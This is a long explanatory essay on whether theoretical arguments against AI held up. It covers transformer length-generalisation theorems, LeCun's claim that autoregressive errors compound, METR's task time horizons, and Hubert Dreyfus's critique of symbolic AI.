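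For harder problems they used two devices. The first is signposts, unique labels attached to the items in the input, which let the model refer to a label instead of a position. The second is to record changes to a variable instead of its values. If a variable starts at 0 and the text records three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0, the model can work out that the variable is now 1 by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one. They proved that, with both devices and an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length.

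They tested the idea by training small transformers, with 25 million weights, on problems of length up to 30 and testing them on lengths up to 60. On parity, transformers using the new format worked well at twice the training length, while those using an ordinary format failed. On swaps of five objects, transformers with signposts performed well up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes improved performance further. These results come from the best three of seven training runs, so they show what the formats make possible more than what a typical run achieves.

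Kraus and colleagues also prompted three existing language models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Numbering the items generally improved the models' results, especially on longer problems. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the problems had at most 30 items, so the tests are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The negative theorem guarantees only that length generalisation fails for some increase in problem length, which could be very large. It does not imply that a model trained on 30 steps must fail at 60. The positive theorem has gaps too. Real vocabularies are finite, although a model with a limited context needs only a limited number of labels, and nobody has shown that ordinary gradient descent finds these solutions reliably.

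### Predictions and trained models

Theory has correctly predicted several failures. Small transformers fail at parity when they must answer immediately, although Chiang and Cholak constructed weights that work. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 could not solve reasoning problems modelled on the theorems. GPT-4 also did worse as the number of dependent steps increased.

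Hahn's lemma implies that attention to a single symbol fades in long inputs, and this prediction led to a repair. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit of 10-bit strings, but on 1,000-bit strings the transformers did hardly better than guessing. When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, the transformers got every answer right. The same change slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when the test sentences were longer than those in training.

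Other limits have had little practical effect because real inputs are short. Hahn proved that his results for parity also hold, in a slightly weaker form, for matching nested brackets of two types. Yet language models write long programs full of nested brackets. Programs rarely nest brackets very deeply, and theorists have constructed transformers that handle any fixed depth of nesting. Hahn noted that for any maximum input length, someone can build a transformer that makes no mistakes, and he did not regard his theorems as conclusive evidence about real systems.

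A model that writes out intermediate steps or uses tools falls outside the conditions of the TC0 theorem. If it can run code, for example, it can count the 1s in a string of a million bits with one line. The theorem still holds for each pass through the network, but the whole system can compute things that are beyond a single pass.

Engineers can use these theorems to predict that a model that answers in a single pass will fail on certain problems when the inputs are long enough, and that adding parameters without adding layers will not prevent it. The theorems also indicate how the amount of written work, and therefore of computation, must grow. But they rarely give the length at which failure begins. A model with a few dozen layers could in principle track the five cups through many thousands of swaps, but training might produce one that fails after 30. The theorems also leave open which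 methods engineers will add. Anyone who read the 2022 result as a forecast about future AI systems had to assume that those systems would keep answering in a single pass, an assumption the paper had already stated.

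## Must small errors ruin every long answer?

Small errors do not have to ruin every long answer, because models can correct some of them and engineers can add checks that catch most of the rest. Writing out steps lets a transformer compute more than it could in a single pass, but each step can also introduce an error. Yann LeCun argues that this risk builds up until a long enough answer is almost certain to be wrong. His formula holds for a model that has a fixed error rate and never corrects a mistake, but real systems need not meet either condition.

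### LeCun's formula

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023. His slide called autoregressive language models, which write an answer one token at a time, "doomed". A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves his posts on the subject. He argued that if e is the probability that a token leaves the "tree" of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

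A 500-token answer is correct 0.7% of the time if e is 0.01 and 61% of the time if e is 0.001. LeCun accepted that training could reduce e but said it could not eliminate the problem. His remedy was a model that does not generate tokens one after another.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that no later token repairs an earlier mistake.

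If the model catches and fixes 95% of its errors, e falls from 0.01 to 0.0005, and the chance that a 500-token answer is correct rises from 0.7% to 78%. But a 10,000-token answer is still correct only 0.7% of the time, because catching a fixed 95% of errors only makes the manageable length 20 times greater.

In other cases repair stops the decline. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model that can move off track and back. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of going off track at each token and, once off track, a 9% chance of returning. After a while it is on track 90% of the time, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 50,000. This fairly describes a mathematics problem in which only the final answer counts, but not a task in which every token must be right.

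LeCun's definition allows a model to correct some mistakes. If an answer that contains a mistake and then a correction counts as correct, it never left the tree of correct answers. Then e includes only the errors that the model fails to fix, so we cannot estimate it by counting every mistake. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, makes a similar point about written reasoning, in which a model can reach a wrong answer and then revise it.

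LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also objects that a few key tokens carry most of the risk. If only 25 of the 500 tokens can go wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, the answer is correct 78% of the time. The odds improve only because the total risk is lower. If those 25 tokens carried all the risk that the formula spreads over 500, each would have a 20% chance of error and the answer would be correct 0.4% of the time.

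### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Long multiplication is a natural test of the argument. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64, not counting the additions. If each product has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of getting them all right falls from 85% for the four-digit numbers to 53% for the eight-digit numbers.

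Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication in 2023 and argued that errors compound exponentially. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) describes their work as a more formal proof of LeCun's view. It also reports that two models often got the last digit of a product wrong when they wrote out the whole answer, although that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The models did better when given the correct earlier digits. Their errors were therefore not independent, since mistakes in the earlier digits made the last digit harder to get right.

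In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) found a more dramatic failure on the Tower of Hanoi, the stack-moving puzzle described earlier, here played with disks. They tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, taking 25 answers for each number of disks, allowing up to 64,000 tokens, and checking every move with a simulator. As they added disks, accuracy eventually fell to almost zero. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) puts the start of the collapse at five or six disks.

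A small, steady error rate could produce much of this collapse. A puzzle with D disks needs at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. The table shows what would happen if a model got each move right 99% of the time and never corrected an error.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
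| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help, which makes sense if they already knew the method and made mistakes carrying it out. But a constant error rate does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, even though they had much of their token budget left.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the models were partly aware of their output limits, that automatic scoring could count a decision to stop as an inability to reason, and that some of Apple's other puzzles had no solution. Output limits can explain failures on very large puzzles. At ten tokens a move, listing the moves for 13 or more disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit is a poor explanation for failures at that size. The comment's stronger point is that a long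 solution need not be difficult, since every move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a different explanation for failures on multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. It suggests that attention becomes imprecise when a task contains many similar tokens, so the model reads the wrong one. The paper's formula matched the observed error rates in several tests, including some in which the prompt supplied the algorithm.

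### Models misled by their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, which had 32 billion weights and answered without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have been 86%.

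The error rate rose as the task went on. To find the cause, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. The more wrong totals they inserted, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a series of mistakes with another mistake. The formula's assumptions were too optimistic here, because one error made the next more likely.

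The effect disappeared in models trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. A sum can be split into parts and added in parallel, so this test is easier than a task in which each step depends on the last.

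The paper's title refers to a consequence of LeCun's own formula. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks small on a short test, but it raises the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues recorded how long people took on 170 tasks, mainly in software and related fields, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to those times. A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, 59 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months.

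This growth shows that e is not fixed. Kwa and colleagues also compared samples of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

The measurements are much less informative about high reliability. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%, and the researchers had too little data to measure 95% horizons with confidence. All the tasks were ones a program could score, and models still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

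The philosopher Toby Ord showed that a formula much like LeCun's fits many of METR's results (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15, and a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

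Ord's failure rate includes only failures that remain after the agent has had a chance to notice and correct its mistakes, not every wrong token. A better agent also has a longer half-life. The exponential decline in Ord's model therefore doesn't set a permanent limit on task length.

Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, in which the failure rate falls the longer an agent has worked without failing. With the typical fitted values, an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But it does worse on short tasks than it would under a constant rate, and its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, instead of about a seventieth. A different curve that fits METR's data about equally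 well gives 99% horizons 20 times longer, so Ord called the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

The curve that changed Ord's mind does not rule out a constant failure rate within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half 180 minutes. The average success rate is then 46% for one-hour tasks and 32% for two-hour tasks. If all tasks shared the single constant rate that gives 46% at one hour, success at two hours would be 21%. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of the result.

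Zhao's next test used repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate stays constant or falls during a task, a model should be no more likely to succeed on both of two attempts at one task than on a single attempt at a task twice as long. He found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. For five leading models, METR's older data pointed towards a rising rate, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a shorter one continued, which METR's data cannot confirm.

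### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning. With an error rate of one in 1,000 moves and no correction, the model's chance of success would have been about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶.

They split the puzzle into single moves and made a fresh call to the model for each one. Each prompt contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model did not have to read a long history that might contain its own mistakes. The model returned a move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. It repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

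If each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes agree on the same alternative, and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ). When p is 0.999 and k is 3, this is about one in a billion, and the chance of completing all the moves without an error is 99.9%. Each additional vote of lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so a billion steps would need a lead of four for the same chance of success. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

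Voting would not help if the model made the same mistake every time. In two test runs on 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times, but a few moves in the full puzzle were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps. Many real tasks have no known division of this kind, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open how widely the method applies. A short program can also solve the puzzle. Still, the model wrote every answer one token at a time, so long tasks do not always require the new kind of model that LeCun proposed.

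### LeCun's position in 2026

At a New York University seminar in September 2025, LeCun repeated that autoregressive models "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He left Meta later that year and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models, systems that predict the consequences of actions. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* (2026) still lists exponential error growth among the weaknesses he sees in language models, but does not quote him on this point.

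LeCun's quoted remarks from 2026 are mostly about understanding the physical world. He acknowledged that language models were becoming "really good at generating code" but denied that this would lead to human-level intelligence (The News, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). In June he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race*, 2026), which is a much weaker objection than calling that path doomed. But in July he was again explaining why he considers language models a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). By October he was also dismissing fears of human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

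### The error rate a long task requires

The formula is useful for working out how reliable each step must be. A model that cannot repair errors can make at most about one error per 720 tokens if it is to get a 500-token answer entirely right half the time. To do so 99% of the time, it can make at most about one per 50,000. A model can therefore do very well on short questions and still be unfit for long unsupervised work.

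But for any finite length and any target success rate below 100%, some error rate above zero is low enough. LeCun is probably right that training will never reduce the error rate e to zero. To establish a fixed limit, he would also need to show that no combination of training, correction and checking can push the error rate below some level above zero, and his argument gives no reason to expect such a level.

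## How well did Hubert Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI hold up?

Hubert Dreyfus's critique held up well on its central point, that people could not program everyday understanding by writing down facts and rules, but it did badly as a forecast of what digital computers would do. Most of the arguments in the earlier sections were about neural networks, whereas Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued against symbolic AI, whose leaders then expected machines to match human thought within decades. He thought that digital computers would make no progress on translating in context or recognising varied patterns, and little on chess. Neural networks running on digital computers now do the first two well, and a program much closer to the kind he criticised succeeded at chess.

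### The 1965 report

Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, studying work on thinking machines. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, opens with forecasts that Herbert Simon made in 1957. Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs.

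Dreyfus saw a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation and still had no good translations. In 1960 the designer of a program that proved simple geometry theorems wrote that hardly any expert doubted machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but no machine did. Dreyfus compared the researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and so kept trying to make gold.

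To explain the pattern, he divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that success in one said little about the others.

| Area | Examples | Forecast for digital computers | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Programmable | Early programs already did this |
| Informal activity | Riddles, translation in context, recognising varied patterns | Intractable | Neural networks translate and recognise images well |
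| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Programmable | A program had already beaten a former Connecticut checkers champion |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, difficult proofs | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016, and now solve research problems in mathematics |

Dreyfus was right that Simon's deadlines were unrealistic. But progress in the second and fourth areas did not require the new kind of computer he had called for.

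### Four assumptions

*What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) traced the field's persistent optimism to four assumptions. One, the biological assumption, is that the brain works, at some level, with the equivalent of on/off switches. A nerve cell looks like a switch because it either fires or stays silent. Dreyfus replied that the information may lie in how often the cell fires, which can vary continuously, say from 40 to 41.5 pulses a second, even if every pulse is all-or-nothing. He left the question to biologists but thought their evidence already counted against the switch model.

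The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to separate pieces of information, whether or not we notice it. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud and compared their reports with a program's steps. *Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) retells Dreyfus's example of a chess player who first notices an undefended rook and only then works through possible moves one by one. A defender of the assumption could say that an unconscious search led the player to the rook. Dreyfus answered that we can describe a process with a calculation even if no calculation takes place, just as we can use equations to describe a planet's orbit although the planet does not solve them.

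The epistemological assumption is weaker. It is that rules can describe all orderly behaviour, and that a computer can use them to reproduce it, even if people follow no rules at all. For example, a cyclist keeps upright by steering along curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule describes what a successful rider does, but not what happens in the rider's mind. Dreyfus doubted that such descriptions could ever be enough to produce skilled behaviour. "The idea is in the pen" makes sense in a conversation about promising authors, but he argued that a program with rules about what fits into fountain pens and playpens could only reject the sentence or guess.

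The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligent behaviour consists of facts that are independent of one another and of the situation. Another of Dreyfus's examples shows the difficulty. "Stay near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand one mile away" to an astronaut on the Moon. No single distance defines "near". A programmer could store a different distance for each situation, but the program would then have to recognise which situation it was in.

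### The relevance regress

Betting on a horse race shows why recognising the situation is difficult. Suppose a program ranks horses by age, jockey and past results. Dreyfus pointed out that other facts may decide the race, such as whether the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. The programmer can add a rule about fights, but many fights make no difference, so the program needs a second rule to pick out the ones that matter, perhaps those that are recent and serious. What makes a fight serious also depends on the circumstances, so a third rule to settle that would face the same problem.

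The program cannot consider every combination of facts that might matter, because even 50 facts have 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. But if it leaves some facts out in advance, it will sometimes leave out the one that decides the race.

Dreyfus found the same regress in planning. Simon's group hoped that their General Problem Solver, a program that reduced the difference between a starting point and a goal step by step, could improve itself. To do so, it would have to distinguish essential operations from inessential ones. A higher-level program could make that distinction for it, but only if something made a similar distinction for the higher-level program. The regress stops when the programmer makes the distinction, which is the part that requires intelligence.

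Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because their needs and experience make some things stand out while the rest stay at the edge of awareness, so they do not begin with a neutral list of facts.

The regress is a good argument that any system, human or mechanical, must at some point apply a rule without consulting another explicit rule. But a computer already does this at the lowest level, where its circuits carry out instructions without looking up how to do so. The argument therefore shows that a programmer cannot make a computer pick out what is relevant just by adding more rules about relevance, but it does not show that a digital computer can never do so.

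### Papert's reply

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave the most detailed reply of the time. He wrote with open contempt and called his memo "A Budget of Fallacies". He separated three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that the field was stagnating, and that the limit was close to what programs had already achieved.

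On the first claim, Papert objected that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard. A betting program that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, but so will most people. He also questioned whether the list of possibly relevant facts was really infinite. These objections weaken Dreyfus's wording more than his argument, because the regress can arise from a finite list and fallible people can still be better than a program at noticing what matters.

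Papert's criticism was stronger on the size of computers. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade or so, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also tended to treat the failure of one method as proof that no method would work.

Another of Papert's objections looks even stronger today. Dreyfus held that a digital computer could handle only clear-cut information. Papert replied that a definite symbol can stand for an undetermined number, so a machine made of definite parts can represent indefinite things. Neural networks do something similar when they store a word's meaning as a list of exact numbers that place it closer to some words than to others.

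Papert denied any stagnation and said that performance was improving steadily. Four years later, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field and came closer to Dreyfus's view. Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote his finding that most workers in AI and related fields confessed to pronounced disappointment. Lighthill attributed this partly to the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program's store of knowledge gets larger.

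### What Dreyfus wrote about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". He also reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw in 1960. In *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, Martin and Williams (2025) show how journalists later turned this report of one game into a prediction that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

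In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting future ones. The wording supports him, but Papert asked what the sentence was for. If Mac Hack was a significant advance, the boundary Dreyfus had called near was further away than he thought. If it was not a significant advance because it fell short of the world championship, he was accusing researchers of self-delusion for failing to reach a level few people reach.

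In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next day Dreyfus said on television that he had accepted from the beginning that a computer could, in principle, play world-champion chess. Martin and Williams find some support for this in his 1965 report, which says that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But the report also lists chess among "uncomputable games", by which Dreyfus seems to have meant games that no computer could master in practice.

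Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as a choice between two ways for a computer to play chess. It could trace every possible game, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰. Or it could use a shortcut, as computers do in nim, but nobody knows a shortcut of this kind for chess. In nim, players take turns removing matches from one row at a time, and whoever takes the last match wins. A winning move leaves an even number of 1s in every column when the row sizes are written in binary. For example, rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101, and taking two matches from the first row leaves 001, 100 and 101.

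The remaining method was to search only promising moves, chosen by rules of thumb. Dreyfus expected this to fail because experts know when to break such rules and cannot fully explain how they know.

Papert's figures show why faster machines mattered. With about 30 legal moves in each chess position, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. In checkers, with about seven legal moves, it means considering only about 118,000. A computer a million times faster could look only about four moves further ahead in chess by the same method, but even a few extra moves make a program much stronger.

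Deep Blue combined very fast search with a method that, according to Martin and Williams, Dreyfus had overlooked. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had made successfully in the same position. This let it use experts' judgement without anyone having to turn that judgement into rules. Martin and Williams compare this with the way language models learn from human writing. The comparison is useful, but the stored games don't fully explain the victory, because most positions after the opening are new. In those, Deep Blue relied on search and a formula for scoring positions. Chess therefore counts against Dreyfus even if we read him only as a critic of symbolic AI.

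### The frame problem, expert systems and Cyc

Outside games, programs built on hand-written knowledge ran into difficulties much like those Dreyfus described. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, both supporters of symbolic AI, identified the frame problem, which is that a program that reasons by logic needs premises about what each action leaves unchanged. Someone who looks up a number in a telephone book still has his telephone afterwards, but the program cannot conclude this without such a premise. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it could need almost 100,000 of them.

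Logicians later largely solved the technical frame problem by finding compact ways to state that facts persist unless something changes them. Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the broader problem of working out which facts are relevant to a situation. This broader problem is essentially Dreyfus's regress, and better notation does not solve it.

Expert systems avoided the broader problem by applying specialists' rules only in narrow fields. The computer manufacturer DEC began using one called XCON in 1980 to check that customers' orders contained the right parts, and XCON had processed about 80,000 orders by 1986. This success is consistent with Dreyfus's 1965 claim that some skilled work, such as choosing investments by fixed procedures, was stereotyped enough to formalise.

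The systems did much worse when a case went beyond their rules. In 1984 McCarthy described giving MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, a case of cholera. It recommended two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would have killed the bacteria, but without treatment for dehydration the patient would have died first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no general knowledge of what keeps a patient alive.

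Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in the same year to supply such knowledge. His team wrote common sense into a logical language by hand, including facts as basic as that people stay dead once they die. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts, roughly 100 times his estimate, after more than 1,000 person-years of work. It had some commercial uses but never came close to the general understanding that Lenat wanted.

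Cyc also tested Marvin Minsky's 1968 suggestion, quoted by Dreyfus, that "a million facts would be necessary for great intelligence". Minsky had admitted that the programs of the time worked best with exactly the facts they needed and bogged down as more were added. Cyc grew to many millions of facts. Its failure does not prove that 100 million would also be too few, but it is the best evidence that Dreyfus was right about hand-written common sense.

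### Were neural networks an exception?

Dreyfus did not rule out neural networks in 1972. He wrote that a digital computer could simulate a large network of randomly connected nerve cells, and that such a simulation would not be a program of the kind Simon and Minsky had in mind. This concession is hard to reconcile with his broader argument that a digital computer program's behaviour must be either strictly rule-bound or arbitrary. In a trained network, the computer follows exact rules of arithmetic, but nobody has written a rule for what "in" means or for which facts are relevant.

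By 1988 Hubert Dreyfus was defending neural networks. He and Stuart Dreyfus argued that researchers had abandoned them too early, partly because of a philosophical prejudice in favour of breaking everything into simple elements. Their suggestion that everyday understanding might depend on recognising patterns, which networks did better than symbolic programs, has held up very well.

Dreyfus still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. He and his brother thought a network might need a brain-like structure, a human-like body and human needs to choose the generalisations people find appropriate. In 1992 he supported the point with a story, probably a legend, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. In 2007 he argued that a machine would need a detailed model of a human body, including its needs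 and pleasures, to find significant what we do.

Networks sometimes learn the wrong pattern, so Dreyfus's worry was reasonable. But language models make sense of most everyday requests without a body or bodily needs. Developers also train them on people's ratings of their answers, which gives them some of our sense of what is appropriate. A network therefore does not need a human-like body to generalise acceptably in language.

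### Intelligence without a body

In the preface to *What Computers Can't Do*, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote that Dreyfus saw computers as limited more by lacking a body than by lacking a mind. Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, because people have bodies that can sit, a person who walks into a room sees a chair immediately as something to sit on. They don't first register shapes and then work out that one of them is a chair.

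Translation is a good test because Dreyfus thought it required a human grasp of context. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, discuss the sentences "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A system that applies rules to one sentence at a time may translate "duck" as the bird. A statistical system can use "football" to infer that she lowered her head, and a language model can use the whole passage. Centrone and colleagues conclude that the strong performance of language models calls Dreyfus's critique into question, at least if we judge by behaviour.

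Dreyfus was also describing human experience, and a correct translation does not show that the model experiences a football as something to avoid. But he used the description to predict what computers could not do, and that prediction failed.

Dreyfus's critique can be partly defended by treating language models as a collaboration between people and machines. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT as one component of a larger system that includes the people who wrote its training texts and those who write its prompts. The writers of the training texts had bodies and lived in a human world, so a model can use what they learned about footballs without having seen one. On this reading, intelligence in language may depend on bodies at some point in its history. This is a much weaker claim than Dreyfus's, because it sets no limit on what a computer can do with the writing.

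Other assessments disagree about whether Dreyfus was too skeptical of AI or not skeptical enough. Schuering and Schmid argue in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that hybrids of neural and symbolic AI are coming closer to disproving his claims about what computers cannot do. Sharkey thinks Dreyfus became too receptive to neural networks because he neglected consciousness. This objection is about what intelligence is, so better performance by a network would not answer it.

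### How far was the argument a priori?

Only part of Dreyfus's argument was a priori. He conceded in 1965 that he could not set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approximate human thinking, and that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines would bring. He relied on published results to argue that AI research was stagnating. Martin and Williams describe his main argument as a diagnosis, in which he observed a pattern of success and failure and offered the best explanation he could find. His regress argument was the theoretical part, and he used it to claim that the difficulties were permanent.

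A simpler explanation than Dreyfus's is that symbolic AI lacked computing power and data. This is largely correct for chess, where faster search did most of what Dreyfus thought would take human insight. It works less well for common sense. Cyc's developers had over 30 years of improving hardware, but the extra speed did not solve the problem of choosing which facts to write down or which ones the program should use. Neural networks gained far more from the same improvements because they could learn from large collections of text and images.

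The comparison between Cyc and language models is uncontrolled, because companies have spent far more on language models than anyone spent on Cyc. A symbolic system that learned its rules from data might also have done better than one that people wrote by hand. But the remedy would still have been to stop writing the knowledge by hand, as Dreyfus's argument about relevance implied.

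## Why did the failed arguments mislead?

The failed arguments misled mainly because people drew wider conclusions than the premises supported. The premises were often true, including Dreyfus's premise about hand-written common sense. Five errors account for most of the failures, and some arguments contain more than one.

### Five errors

Readers tend to remember a theorem's conclusion and forget which systems it covers. For example, they took Minsky and Papert's theorems about one-layer perceptrons to show a weakness of neural networks in general. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they claim. A task might be impossible for any computer, possible but too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data, beyond what the model can represent, or not a computation at all. Minsky and Papert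 proved a limit on what a model can represent, but on one reading their doubts about multilayer networks were about how much computation those networks would require, which would need a separate proof.

A loose comparison can mislead in the same way. An n-gram model predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, using counts from its training text. It cannot add arbitrarily long whole numbers, because long enough numbers do not fit in that span. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Guerzhoy takes the phrase to rest on an analogy with n-gram models. The n-gram model's limit applies to transformers only if they work in the same way.

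Critics also assumed that a network could not learn what its designers had not built into it. Marcus reasoned this way about variables. But Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to attach values to variables by using its internal lists of numbers as a kind of addressable memory, although nobody had designed it to do so. They also report that models trained only on text in which subjects stand next to their verbs still made subjects and verbs agree when many words separated them. The absence of a component from a network's design therefore doesn't show that training won't produce it. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many skeptical arguments depend on what networks can learn, even when they appear to be about what networks can represent or compute.

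Another error is to treat the only known explanation as the only possible one. Fodor and Pylyshyn could explain systematicity with a symbolic system and inferred that any systematic mind must contain one. The strength of such an inference depends on how thoroughly researchers have searched for alternatives, and in 1988 they had only small networks to examine.

A current argument has the same weakness. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems, and no model we can make, with or without computers, captures how such systems behave. Rapaport (2023) replied to their earlier book that they had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics and had not ruled out other kinds of theory. He added that we may not need a perfect model of the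 human brain. His second point is stronger, because a machine can match what people do without predicting what any particular person will do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that leaked test questions and badly built tests have compromised prominent benchmarks. Even if they are right, this removes some evidence against their view but does not repair the gap in their argument.

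Worst-case results misled people because they show only that a method fails on some input or at some length, not that it fails on the inputs people care about. In Gold's theorem, for example, an opponent can choose the order of the sentences to confuse the learner, but people don't talk to children that way.

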